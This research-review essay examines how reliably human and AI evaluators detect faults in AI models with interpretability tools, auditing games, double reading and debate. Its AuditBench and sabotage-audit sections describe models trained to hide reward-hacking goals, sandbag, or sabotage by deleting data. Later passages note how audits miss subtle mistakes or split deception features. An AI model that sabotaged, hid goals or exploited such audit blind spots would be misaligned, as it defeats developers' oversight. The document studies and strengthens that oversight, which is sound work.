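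Interpretability tools might still be better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them, but in four published cases a knowledgeable evaluator would probably have thought of the explanation without the tool. In each case, a natural-language autoencoder had helped researchers explain strange behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. Each model named the cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The tool may have helped to confirm the explanations. Four cases is a small sample, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes.

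In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues warn against dismissing the tools. The study mostly tested simple behaviour, such as coding mistakes, whose causes anyone can check by editing the prompt. In its published reports on new models, Anthropic uses similar tools to answer questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model knew it was hiding something. Most of these case studies don't show what a reader would have concluded from the conversation alone, so it is unclear what the internals added. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive until the tools do better on questions with known answers.

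### Agents compared with experts on model circuits

The conversation helps less when the question is what a particular part of a network does. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six circuits. A circuit is a group of components that carry out a task together. One of the six completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Human researchers had already published an explanation of each circuit.

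The agent studied one component at a time. In each round, it read the latest results, listed three to five hypotheses and chose new experiments to test them. For example, it could replace a component's output on one sentence with its output on another and measure how the model's answer changed. On average, it made about 14 tool calls over four or five rounds before settling on an explanation. A simpler version of the system received a fixed set of results and had to explain them in one attempt.

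Both versions often agreed with the human experts, and the agent did about as well as the simpler version. This is surprising if designing experiments is an important part of expertise. The scoring may have hidden some of the benefit, because it compared only the final explanations and gave the agent no credit for finding out whether an explanation also held for other kinds of sentence.

Opus 4.1 had also memorised some of the answers. It could list the components of the circuit for "Mary" and their functions without running any experiments, although its output during the task never mentioned recognising it. To find out how much it relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of noise into the results. Accuracy hardly changed until noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. Opus's answers therefore depended at least partly on the evidence, but memory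 may have filled in for missing evidence at moderate levels of noise.

The experts' explanations were not always right either. One study had described a component of the "Mary" circuit in another model as attending to the previous word. Haklay and colleagues checked this on 150 ordinary texts and found that the component attended most to the previous word in only 42% of them. An agent that described the component more accurately would have lost points for disagreeing with the study.

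For five of the circuits, the researchers also compared people and agents without treating either as correct. Both had sorted the components into groups by function. Swapping the weights of two components with the same function should hardly change the model's output, so the researchers used the effects of such swaps to score each grouping from −1 to 1. The score is higher when components resemble the others in their group more than those outside it. The experts' groups averaged 0.13 across the five circuits, the agent's −0.01 and random groups −0.24.

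On this measure, the agent closed about 63% of the gap between random sorting and expert work. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the agent, since a published circuit can represent months of work by several people. The agent's best attempt also beat the experts on three of the five circuits, though picking the best of fifteen attempts favours it. The averages suggest that the experts had noticed structure the agent usually missed. Unlike the agreement score, these averages do not depend on accepting the experts' descriptions.

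### Pooling agents and adding a person

Anthropic's 2025 agents played an auditing game that human teams had already tried. AuditBench describes the model's hidden goal as reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a model's work is scored. Three of the four human teams found the goal. AuditBench also mentions a different game, in which human auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

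Working alone, Anthropic's investigator agent found the hidden goal in 13% of its attempts. It could use interpretability tools and search the training data, and both were key to its success. Its main weakness was fixating on early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%.

That is less than pooling could have achieved. If each agent had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one agent in a group of four would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one in a group of ten would succeed 75% of the time. In its summary, Anthropic says only that there were many agents. If there were more than four, either they tended to make the same mistakes or the agent that combined their findings sometimes failed to recognise the right answer.

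Three of the four human teams won, but four teams are too few to prove that people were better than the agents. The human teams' true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The researchers had also used the game to develop their agent, so its results could look better than they would on a new model. Anthropic notes that agents sometimes fail where people wouldn't, for instance by losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a human auditor to the same extent.

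*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) describes an audit in which a person and an agent worked together. The researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and trained two harmless versions for comparison. An internal version of Petri then produced about 2,100 test conversations, with summaries and scores. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs.

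Bowman classified all five models correctly, with more than 97% confidence for the saboteurs and less than 50% suspicion of the harmless models. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32, or one time in ten if the guesser knew that three were saboteurs. The automated report alone identified only the most blatant saboteur.

The agent had almost always flagged the other two saboteurs' sabotage correctly in individual conversations, but these findings were missing from the overall report and had little effect on the average scores. All five models misbehaved more than the versions of Claude that customers use, so the sabotage was hard to see among many milder faults. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations, including those the agent had rated as bizarre.

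It is hard to tell how much specialist skill this took. In one conversation, a saboteur's written reasoning mentioned its hidden goal, which most careful readers would have understood. An experienced auditor knows not to rely on an average and where to look instead, but requiring the agent to check its highest-scoring conversations might have partly replaced that knowledge. Treutlein and colleagues tested only one person, so they can't separate the benefit of expertise from the benefit of a second look by a human.

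The saboteurs also did not try to hide, and Bowman identified them from what they did and wrote. The audit is therefore evidence about human judgment, but it shows very little about what a person could learn from activations. Treutlein and colleagues expect models that make only subtle, plausible mistakes to be much harder to catch, because no single conversation would be incriminating and an auditor might have to compare average performance across many tasks.

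### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In at least one area, chess, people have learned from the internals of a model that plays far better than any human. AlphaZero taught itself the game, and Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, extracted concepts from its activations and taught them to four grandmasters who had held world championship titles.

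They defined a concept as a direction v in the activations that separates the line of play AlphaZero prefers from a worse one. To find it, they solved the problem

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here, zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after t moves of the better and the worse line. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, makes most of those entries zero. Schut and colleagues then removed the 97.6% of concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn from examples. They also dropped more than a quarter of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not represent them consistently better than human games did.

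Each grandmaster solved chess puzzles chosen to illustrate three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, without ever looking at activations. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
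| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying the solutions and 47% afterward. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but with eight improvements and two declines adding up to 11 extra puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.3. The gain would still be statistically significant at 0.3, but by a much smaller margin. If we count only whether each concept improved or declined, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

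The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. The researchers did make this comparison with AI students, which learned more from puzzles about one concept than from random positions. The grandmasters may have learned the particular concepts, or that these puzzles usually had a surprising answer. Schut and colleagues consider the second explanation less likely for players who routinely look for unusual moves, but present the result only as a proof of concept.

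Success depended on both an algorithm that searched the activations and people who could understand the resulting examples. In one puzzle, White moves a bishop to provoke a small weakness in Black's pawns, which makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. Schut and colleagues could describe the concept behind such puzzles only roughly, but one grandmaster who had solved none of the first four puzzles for that concept later solved two of four new ones. The grandmasters relied on their knowledge of chess and didn't need to know anything about neural networks. Weaker players did not take part, so the study can't show how much chess knowledge the lessons required.

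## Whether lay scores understate or overstate what auditors could find

The grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero's puzzles because they already knew so much about chess. Crowd workers have no comparable knowledge of neural networks, so their scores may understate how well trained auditors would do on the same tests. But those tests are much easier than any audit, so the scores may also overstate how likely auditors are to succeed in one.

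The answer may also depend on which question we ask: how high experts would score on the same test, whether they would rank explanation methods in the same order, how often evaluators see something that isn't there, or how much of an auditor's job the test covers.

### A crowd study as a lower bound

In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) briefly argue that the lay scores in their own crowd study understate what auditors could find. Their tool, Barlow, uses a network's features to show engineers when an image classifier fails. In one example, a classifier got 31% of purse photographs wrong overall, but 42% of those in which a certain feature was weak. An engineer can act on this only after working out that the feature responds to buckles.

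To find out whether people could understand such features, the researchers showed 312 crowd workers 1,200 visualizations. Each contained the photographs that activated a feature most strongly, heatmaps of where it activated, and copies of the photographs altered to activate it even more. Almost every visualization was shown to five workers, which gave 5,971 answers. Workers described the feature, rated how easy this was and how confident they felt, and said which pictures had helped. Average ratings for ease and confidence were both above 3 for more than 800 visualizations. There were only about 11 for which most workers said that neither the heatmaps nor the altered photographs were useful.

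Crowd workers don't normally debug models with such pictures, so Singla and colleagues called these results "likely to be a lower bound on the true effectiveness" for engineers. But the study did not measure whether any description was correct. Workers found a feature linked to scuba divers easy to describe, but their short descriptions included "tube or human", "glowing faces" and "monkey-like". A program that compares the meanings of words gave these descriptions an average similarity of 0, on a scale where 1 means identical.

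Self-ratings may even be an upper bound, because beginners rated explanations higher than experts did in Chouman and colleagues' study. Engineers might therefore have rated Barlow's pictures as harder to understand than lay raters did.

Singla and colleagues also held one-hour sessions in which 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft each looked at two groups of photographs. The researchers had chosen the first group because crowd workers found its features easy to describe, and they picked the second at random. Ten practitioners could describe the features in both groups, and the other four could do so for only one group. Those four struggled with features that mixed several concepts, such as sky and wires, or couldn't tell how a feature's appearance changed with its activation.

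These sessions can't confirm that lay scores are a lower bound on what auditors could find, because the practitioners' descriptions had no answer key either and no crowd workers did the same task. The practitioners did more than name features. One decided that a feature used to recognise seat belts actually detected hair, and that the model shouldn't rely on it. Engineering knowledge may help more with such judgments than with naming, but the crowd study did not include them.

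### What would make lay scores a minimum

Lay scores are a useful minimum for what auditors could find only if crowd workers lack knowledge that helps in reading the explanation, the explanation contains information they miss, and picking up more of that information raises the score.

Long practice with one kind of image helps radiologists and fingerprint examiners, but most of their advantage does not carry over to other kinds. Few people have had that much practice with network features. How much knowledge matters also depends on the form of the explanation. Anyone can look at nine photographs, but some methods describe a neuron with a logical formula, such as "cat OR dog". According to *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), judging these explanations requires understanding logical formulas and being deeply familiar with the task. Lay scores are therefore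 more likely to understate what auditors could find with formulas than with photographs.

Zimmermann and colleagues designed the photograph trial to require no specialist knowledge. They asked crowd workers which set of reference images a new photograph fitted better, a question workers could answer without knowing the purpose of the task.

A better evaluator does not always gain more from an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to other models that had to predict the effect of editing a prompt. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims were often wrong. A strong predictor may still be more accurate overall, so a weak evaluator's score can be a lower bound on a strong evaluator's score even when the weak evaluator gains more from the explanation.

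### How much could an expert add?

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows what a lay score leaves open. Suppose an explanation contains enough information to settle a share a of the trials in a two-choice test, and an evaluator reads that information correctly in a share e of those trials. In all other trials, the evaluator guesses and is right half of the time. Then

accuracy = ae + ½(1 − ae) = 0.5 + 0.5ae

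With a = 0.6, an evaluator with e = 0.90 scores 77% and one with e = 0.99 scores 80%, which is the most anyone can score with this explanation, however much they know. Researchers would need about 3,600 answers from each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, even if everyone within a group were equally good, and the ten experts in Borowski and colleagues' comparison gave 1,600 in total.

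The score alone does not determine a and e. An accuracy of 77% could also come from a = 0.9 and e = 0.6, and then a perfect reader would reach 95%. The crowd workers' score is a lower bound in both cases, but it understates what an expert could do by 3 points in one and 18 in the other. Testing a second group that reads the explanations better would help distinguish the two cases. The small gaps between experts and lay raters suggest that lay raters miss little when the task uses photographs, though the experts may also have missed information because they had too little practice.

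Sometimes the photographs that most strongly activate a unit don't contain enough information for even an expert to identify what it detects. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that for a feather detector, these photographs would probably all show birds. A rater who picks the bird will be right in the two-choice test, but an ornithologist could not tell from the photographs whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks or the greenery in the background.

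Tools for language models can have the same problem. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' examples, the model Gemma had to write an introduction for a tabloid story about a television star who "gave the crew more than expected". It invented a tale of secret charity, but not when "crew" was replaced with "fans". The natural-language autoencoder's description of the word "crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, so the evaluator wrongly concluded that the word didn't matter. Across many such cases, even an evaluator who read the tool's output for every word would have found the cause stated explicitly only 1.2% of the time.

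### Small gaps over many steps

A three-point gap can matter much more in an audit, because an audit has many steps. Suppose an audit has ten steps that must all succeed, the steps succeed or fail independently, and the explanation always contains what the evaluator needs. The evaluator with e = 0.90 then finishes about 35% of audits (0.90¹⁰), and the one with e = 0.99 finishes about 90% (0.99¹⁰).

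Most of this difference comes from assuming that the steps are independent. If a model is either readable throughout or not at all, each evaluator succeeds or fails at all ten steps together, and the two evaluators finish 90% and 99% of audits. Real audits probably fall between these extremes, since a wrong idea early in an audit can spoil several later steps.

Auditors can also correct mistakes if they notice them. If the weaker evaluator made a second, independent attempt at each failed step, they would finish 90% of audits instead of 35%. But people often repeat their mistakes. When fingerprint examiners were retested, they repeated 30% of their wrong exclusions. If auditors' failures recurred at that rate, the weaker evaluator would finish 74% of audits.

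Missing information also compounds across steps. Suppose the explanation settles each step with a probability of only 0.6, and there is no list of options to guess from. Even a perfect reader would then finish 0.6¹⁰ = 0.6% of audits, and the evaluator with e = 0.90 would finish 0.2%. The same scores of 77% and 80% are therefore compatible with expertise making a very large difference to an audit or almost none.

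### Why lay scores may promise too much

Lay scores may overstate what auditors could find, partly because researchers choose photographs that activate units unusually strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues drew each unit's strongly activating reference and test photographs from the 200 that activated it most, out of about a million. An auditor who watches a model at work will mostly see activations weaker than these top 0.02%. Accuracy fell sharply when the test photographs came from the 99th percentile, which is still a high level of activation.

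The harder test would be unfair if its photographs activated the unit for a different reason than the reference images did. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this by looking for a separate peak in the distribution of activations, but the distribution tapered off smoothly. A unit could respond to two things without producing two peaks, but then the original score would also have given too simple a picture of the unit.

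Having only two options also makes the task easier. With k options, accuracy in the simple model is ae + (1 − ae)/k, so the evaluator who scores 77% with two options scores 54% with a hundred. Even 54% is generous, because it assumes that information that separates two options can also pick out one of a hundred.

Researchers disagree about whether finding the right hypothesis is the hardest part of an audit. *AuditBench* describes checking a hypothesis as easy compared with coming up with the right one. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading AI model can nearly always guess the approximate cause of a strange behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts, so they put more weight on choosing between hypotheses. But their evaluators already know what the behaviour is and only have to explain it, whereas an *AuditBench* agent doesn't know what to look for. Choosing between options resembles explaining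 a known behaviour more than searching for an unknown one.

Unlike lay raters, auditors can also question the model, run experiments and drop ideas that fail, which weakens the case that lay scores overstate what auditors could find. In *AuditBench*, an activation oracle raised the agent's success on the model sceptical about AI laws from 1 run in 16 to 14 in 16. A tool with a mediocre accuracy score could still be useful if it gives auditors hints they can check.

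On the other hand, auditors have to spend time checking false hints, such as the false confessions that models made when steered toward honesty. Even on the models easiest to audit, agents with the steering tool succeeded 11 percentage points less often than agents that could only chat.

### Accepting explanations that mean nothing

The usual two-choice test cannot measure false alarms because one of the options is always right. Other evidence suggests that untrained evaluators accept too much. In Tangen and colleagues' experiment, novices accepted about half of the lookalike fingerprints as matches. In the survey for *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, participants sometimes had to say whether all or none of an explanation's concepts fitted, and they tended to say that all did.

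*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison for sparse autoencoders. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours sorting 16,384 features of a language model into five categories. They inspected a small number themselves, and a program extended their judgments to the rest. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a rule based only on automated scores for feature similarity and explanation quality.

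| Share recognised | Rule based on scores | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Features with good explanations | 84% | 55–75% |
| Noisy features, with no common pattern | 10% | 67–87% |
| Features that split one concept arbitrarily | 77% | 23–44% |

The rule classified 58% of the noisy features as well explained. At the midpoints of their ranges, the researchers accepted about 65% of the good explanations and at most 23% of the noisy features. Their d′ is therefore at least 1.1 and their criterion about 0.2, compared with 0.8 and −0.6 for the rule. So the researchers were much stricter and probably somewhat better at telling the two kinds of feature apart.

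This is only indirect evidence about lay raters, because language models scored the explanations. The correct answers for 233 features are also judgments, made by one of the paper's authors after consulting labels and reasons from Claude Opus 4.8. The three researchers agreed only partly (kappa of 0.48 to 0.66), mainly because some were stricter about what counted as noise.

The labels the researchers assigned themselves scored 0.60 to 0.65 on macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and gives every category equal weight. The labels the program added scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The researchers' full sets, which include both, scored 0.37 to 0.41, against 0.36 for the rule, so the overall score alone would have made expertise look almost worthless.

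### Whether experts would rank methods differently

Lay scores can be too low or too high and still rank explanation methods correctly. Doshi-Velez and Kim write that a test's result should ideally depend only on the quality of the explanation. In the simple model, this means that people read the same share e of every explanation, so a method with a higher a always scores higher.

Lay raters and experts can rank two methods differently if one method is harder for lay raters to read. Suppose photographs contain enough information to answer 60% of trials and logical formulas enough to answer 80%, and raters guess between two options whenever they can't work out the answer. Lay raters who can use that information in 90% of the trials with photographs but only half of those with formulas would score 77% with photographs and 70% with formulas. Experts who can use it 90% of the time with both would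 score 77% and 86%.

Experts, lay participants and crowd workers all did better with photographs than with synthetic images, so the ranking seems reliable on the easy version of the test. The evidence is thinner for sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that crowd workers rated a language model's sparse features as more interpretable than its neurons, on a scale from 0 to 100. It acknowledges that the selection of annotators influenced the results, and that a truly random sample would probably have varied more.

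Sparse autoencoders helped auditing agents little in *AuditBench*. This does not contradict the crowd workers' ranking, because *AuditBench* compared autoencoders with other auditing tools and with chat alone, not with single neurons. Sparse features could be easier to understand than neurons and still be of little use for finding a model's hidden behaviour.

The test itself can also distort a ranking, whoever the raters are. The usual test of descriptions measures only recall, as Oikarinen and colleagues pointed out. Even an expert who followed the instructions would therefore have to give full marks to both an exact description and one that is far too broad.

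### Faults that a test of single features cannot show

Some faults appear only when an evaluator compares features. A researcher in Kim and colleagues' study found a feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not to "state". A second feature responded only to "state". Both had accurate explanations, so each could have passed if tested alone. The researcher noticed the arbitrary split by reading the two features' examples side by side.

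Such splits were rare. In their final labels, the three researchers put only 18 to 57 of the 16,384 features in this category. But the splits could still matter in an audit. If a model's features for deception were split this way, an auditor who monitored only one of them would miss every case that activated the other, even if lay raters had understood both features perfectly.

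## Choosing and testing evaluators for scalable oversight

A developer who misreads an interpretability score can drop a useful tool, trust a useless one, or pick the worse of two. Avoiding the first mistake takes little effort. If crowd workers score badly with a tool, the developer can train a few people to use it and test them again.

Trusting a useless tool does more harm than ranking two tools wrongly, because a faulty model may go into use after an audit that found nothing wrong. A high score on an easy test can't rule out that the tool is useless. The developer needs to know whether auditors find more of the model's faults when they use the tool, and whether they still report faults when the tool's output is meaningless. To avoid ranking two tools wrongly, the developer should ask trained auditors to use both on equally hard cases.

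These checks only work if somebody has measured the auditors' skill. Radiology and forensic science have long had to measure the skill of their experts, and the basic method in both is to test them on cases whose answers the organisers know. The fingerprint researchers knew which finger had left each print, so they could count false identifications that nobody would have noticed in casework.

Test sets usually contain a far higher share of positive cases than ordinary work. A third of the mammograms in Lewis and colleagues' test showed cancer. In real screening, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, only three or four women in every 1,000 have it. A person's results on a test set may therefore be a poor predictor of how many cancers they catch at work.

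### Why people miss rare targets

In laboratory searches, making targets rarer can by itself raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why. Each comparison was between searches in which about half of the images contained a target and searches in which at most 30% did, usually 2% to 5%.

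When targets were rare, people became much stricter about reporting one. Their response criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), while their d′ did not change significantly. The real shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects. More than half of the qualifying comparisons were left out because they lacked the necessary data.

Searchers seem to use one threshold for how much evidence they need before calling something a target and another for how long they look before giving up. When targets are rare, searchers demand more evidence and may also stop sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which more than a third of the cancers that radiologists missed were in areas they had not looked at directly. A fixed procedure like the one Khanna and colleagues tested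 might reduce early stopping.

Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from missing rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices in how far their criterion shifted, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners both missed targets more often when they were rare. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

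Feedback after every trial made the shift larger by about one standard deviation. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback is that there was nothing to find, which probably teaches people to expect nothing. Without feedback, people in some sorting tasks shift the other way and apply a category more broadly as examples of it become rare. Auditors need feedback to become skilled, but constant feedback on mostly sound models could make them too reluctant to report a fault.

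One remedy is to give the feedback when faults are common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments that tested seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only one helped people find more rare targets, and it also produced more false alarms. It inserted short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, among longer periods of rare targets without feedback. For auditors, the equivalent would be a practice session with many faulty models shortly before a real audit.

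### What skill is worth when faults are rare

A strict criterion can be reasonable when faults are rare, because a neutral one can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have a hidden fault. An auditor with a d′ of 1.5 and a neutral criterion (c = 0) flags about 8 of the faulty models, but also about 224 sound ones. An auditor with a d′ of 3 and the same criterion flags about 9 faulty models and 66 sound ones. Only about 3% of the first auditor's flags are correct, compared with 12% of the second's.

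How strict an auditor should be depends on how rare faults are and on what each kind of error costs. If p is the share of faulty models, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

c = (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)]

When p is 1%, a c of 0 is best only if missing a fault is 99 times as bad as investigating a sound model. The table compares this with a case where it is ten times as bad, for which the best c is about 1.5 for the weaker auditor and 0.8 for the stronger one.

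| | d′ = 1.5 | d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Miss costs 99 times as much: faulty models flagged, of 10 | 7.7 | 9.3 |
| Miss costs 99 times as much: sound models flagged, of 990 | 224 | 66 |
| Miss costs 10 times as much: faulty models flagged, of 10 | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Miss costs 10 times as much: sound models flagged, of 990 | 11 | 12 |

If missing a fault would be extremely harmful, the main benefit of a more skilled auditor is having fewer false reports to check. If the developer can check only about a dozen false reports, the more skilled auditor finds nearly eight faults and the less skilled one finds two. A test that measures only how many faults each auditor catches at a lax criterion would hide most of this advantage.

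### Hidden tests and second readers

Estimating a hit rate of 77% to within 10 percentage points takes about 68 faulty models. If only 1% of models are faulty, an auditor would have to examine about 6,800 models to encounter 68 faulty ones. Blind proficiency tests avoid the wait by mixing cases with known answers into ordinary work without telling the examiner which they are. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public crime laboratory, tests its examiners this way.

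Hidden tests can reveal failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. *Individual differences* mentions a miss rate as high as 95% for airport baggage screeners. That figure comes from undercover tests in 2015, when US government inspectors tried to carry mock weapons and explosives through checkpoints. The inspectors knew how screening worked, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary passengers with forbidden items. But an auditor of AI models may also face an opponent that knows how the checks work.

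Developers could secretly test auditors by mixing altered models, some with implanted faults and some sound, into the auditors' normal supply. This would make faults more common, which might also counteract the rare-target effect. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen. The evidence therefore better supports using planted cases to measure auditors than using them to replace a second auditor.

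Breast screening programmes such as England's use double reading, in which two people judge each case separately. If two auditors each had a d′ of 1.5 and a c of 0, and their errors were independent, both would flag about 6 of the ten faulty models and 51 of the sound ones. At least one of them would flag 9.5 of the faulty models, but also 398 sound ones. Compared with using a single auditor, requiring both to agree removes more than three quarters of the false reports but misses about two more faulty models. More of the false reports will remain if the same sound models tend to mislead both auditors. Ulery and colleagues found that fingerprint examiners share some errors.

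Second readers are most useful if they reach a verdict before talking to the first. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied panels whose members discussed the AI debates they were judging. On panels of similar judges, those who were outnumbered gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The pattern was reversed on panels of dissimilar judges, so it would also make sense to choose auditors with different backgrounds or, for AI agents, different underlying models.

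### Keeping irrelevant information away

Information unrelated to the evidence can change an expert's decision. In 2006, the psychologist Itiel Dror and two colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. A colleague told the examiners that this was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched when it linked an American lawyer to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Although they were told to ignore this story, three of the five now said that the prints did not match, and one could not decide.

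Chance is an unlikely explanation for these changes, even with only five examiners. Examiners sometimes change their minds without being told such a story, but Ulery and colleagues found that they changed only about 11% of their identifications on retesting. At that rate, four or more of five examiners would change their minds in fewer than one in 1,000 such experiments. Even at the 31% rate for difficult pairs, this would happen about 3% of the time. However, the experiment can't show how often ordinary case details have such an effect.

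Dror proposes controlling the order in which examiners receive information. They first study the crime-scene print and write down what they see, then look at the suspect's print, and get other case details only if they need them. An AI auditor could similarly record what a tool's output suggests before reading the developer's safety claims or another auditor's verdict. Hiding all context permanently would be a mistake, because some of it is real evidence. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, the conversation was far more useful to the evaluators than the activations were.

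Help from AI needs the same care. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in AI-written text. The assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. An auditing tool that shows what it found, without a conclusion, might also help evaluators trust it appropriately.

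### Evidence from the wrong case

An audit report can reach the right conclusion but cite irrelevant evidence. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested this in July using the language model Qwen 2.5 7B as the auditor. For each of 60 passages from laws and policies, the model wrote reports on what the passage required and cited its evidence.

For some reports, the auditor could use notes and quotations from the passage. For others, the auditor could use the internals of another model, Gemma 2 2B, recorded as it processed the passage, including labelled features from sparse autoencoders. In a control condition, the auditor received internals recorded for a different passage, without being told.

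Reviewers wrote their own account of each passage before seeing any report, so the reports couldn't influence what they counted as correct. They then scored 240 reports from 1 to 5, with higher scores being better for every quality except misuse of evidence.

| Evidence besides the passage | Correctness | Support from the text | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
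| Internals | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Notes and internals | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internals from another case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Reports written with internals alone were about as correct as those written with notes, but they tied their claims to the text less well. The auditor cited nearly as many pieces of evidence when the internals came from the wrong case (9.7 per report) as when they came from the right one (10.1). It cited 96% of the irrelevant feature labels it was given and 93% of the relevant ones. Of the 60 reports based on the wrong internals, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse, and only three of those warned that the evidence was weak.

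A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion was right could have approved those 39 reports. The wrong internals also lowered correctness in 54 of 60 cases compared with the notes. Reports written from notes had no internal evidence to misuse, so their perfect misuse score of 1.00 was almost guaranteed. Reports that combined notes and internals were the most useful, but their evidence packages were also the largest, averaging 23 items against 3 for notes alone.

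Qwen 2.5 7B is a small model, and no human auditor took part. Internals could also add little in this task, because everything the auditor had to find was in the passage. A stronger auditor looking for a hidden fault might make better use of them. But any audit can easily include the same control, which is to give auditors another model's internals. If they are just as confident with those, their confidence doesn't come from the evidence.

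### Sandwiching from 2022 to 2026

All of these tests need cases whose answers somebody knows. For work that supervisors can't judge unaided, researchers use sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model with AI help and experts check the outcome. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues developed it into an experimental design in 2022. In the full version, the non-experts keep questioning or retraining the model until they are satisfied. The experts then compare it with a model they supervised themselves. If it falls short, the researchers improve the supervision method and start again. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt, without experts to check the result.

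Bowman and colleagues' participants could only chat with the model, so their experiment provides no evidence about auditors who read activations. Later work also makes their encouraging result look less like oversight. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to answer exam questions correctly if they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model, though this may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. But part of the original gain could have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy beats both the person alone and the model alone as long as the person knows some things that the model doesn't, and its advantage shrinks as models improve.

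Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people used a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time to answer questions outside their expertise. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. The arguments gave no overall advantage, though they improved accuracy when the model was wrong. In the second, people checked the model's answers online, some with research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

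Carro and colleagues reported a more hopeful result in October 2026. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and people without expertise in the field judged which claim was right. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading the debate to 57.6% afterward (p = 0.028). When judges instead questioned a single AI adviser, assigned either the right or the wrong answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

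The debate judges started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve than the others. Judging from the percentages, 92 people probably judged debates and 80 questioned an adviser. If so, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy after a debate runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes 50%. The two groups' final scores differ by 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 24. People changed their answers in the right direction, but the experiment doesn't establish that debate makes them reliable or works better than a single adviser.

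Combining judges through weighted voting helped more, raising human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. AI judges benefited less consistently. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop was not quite significant. Developers who want to replace human judges with AI would have to test each model separately.

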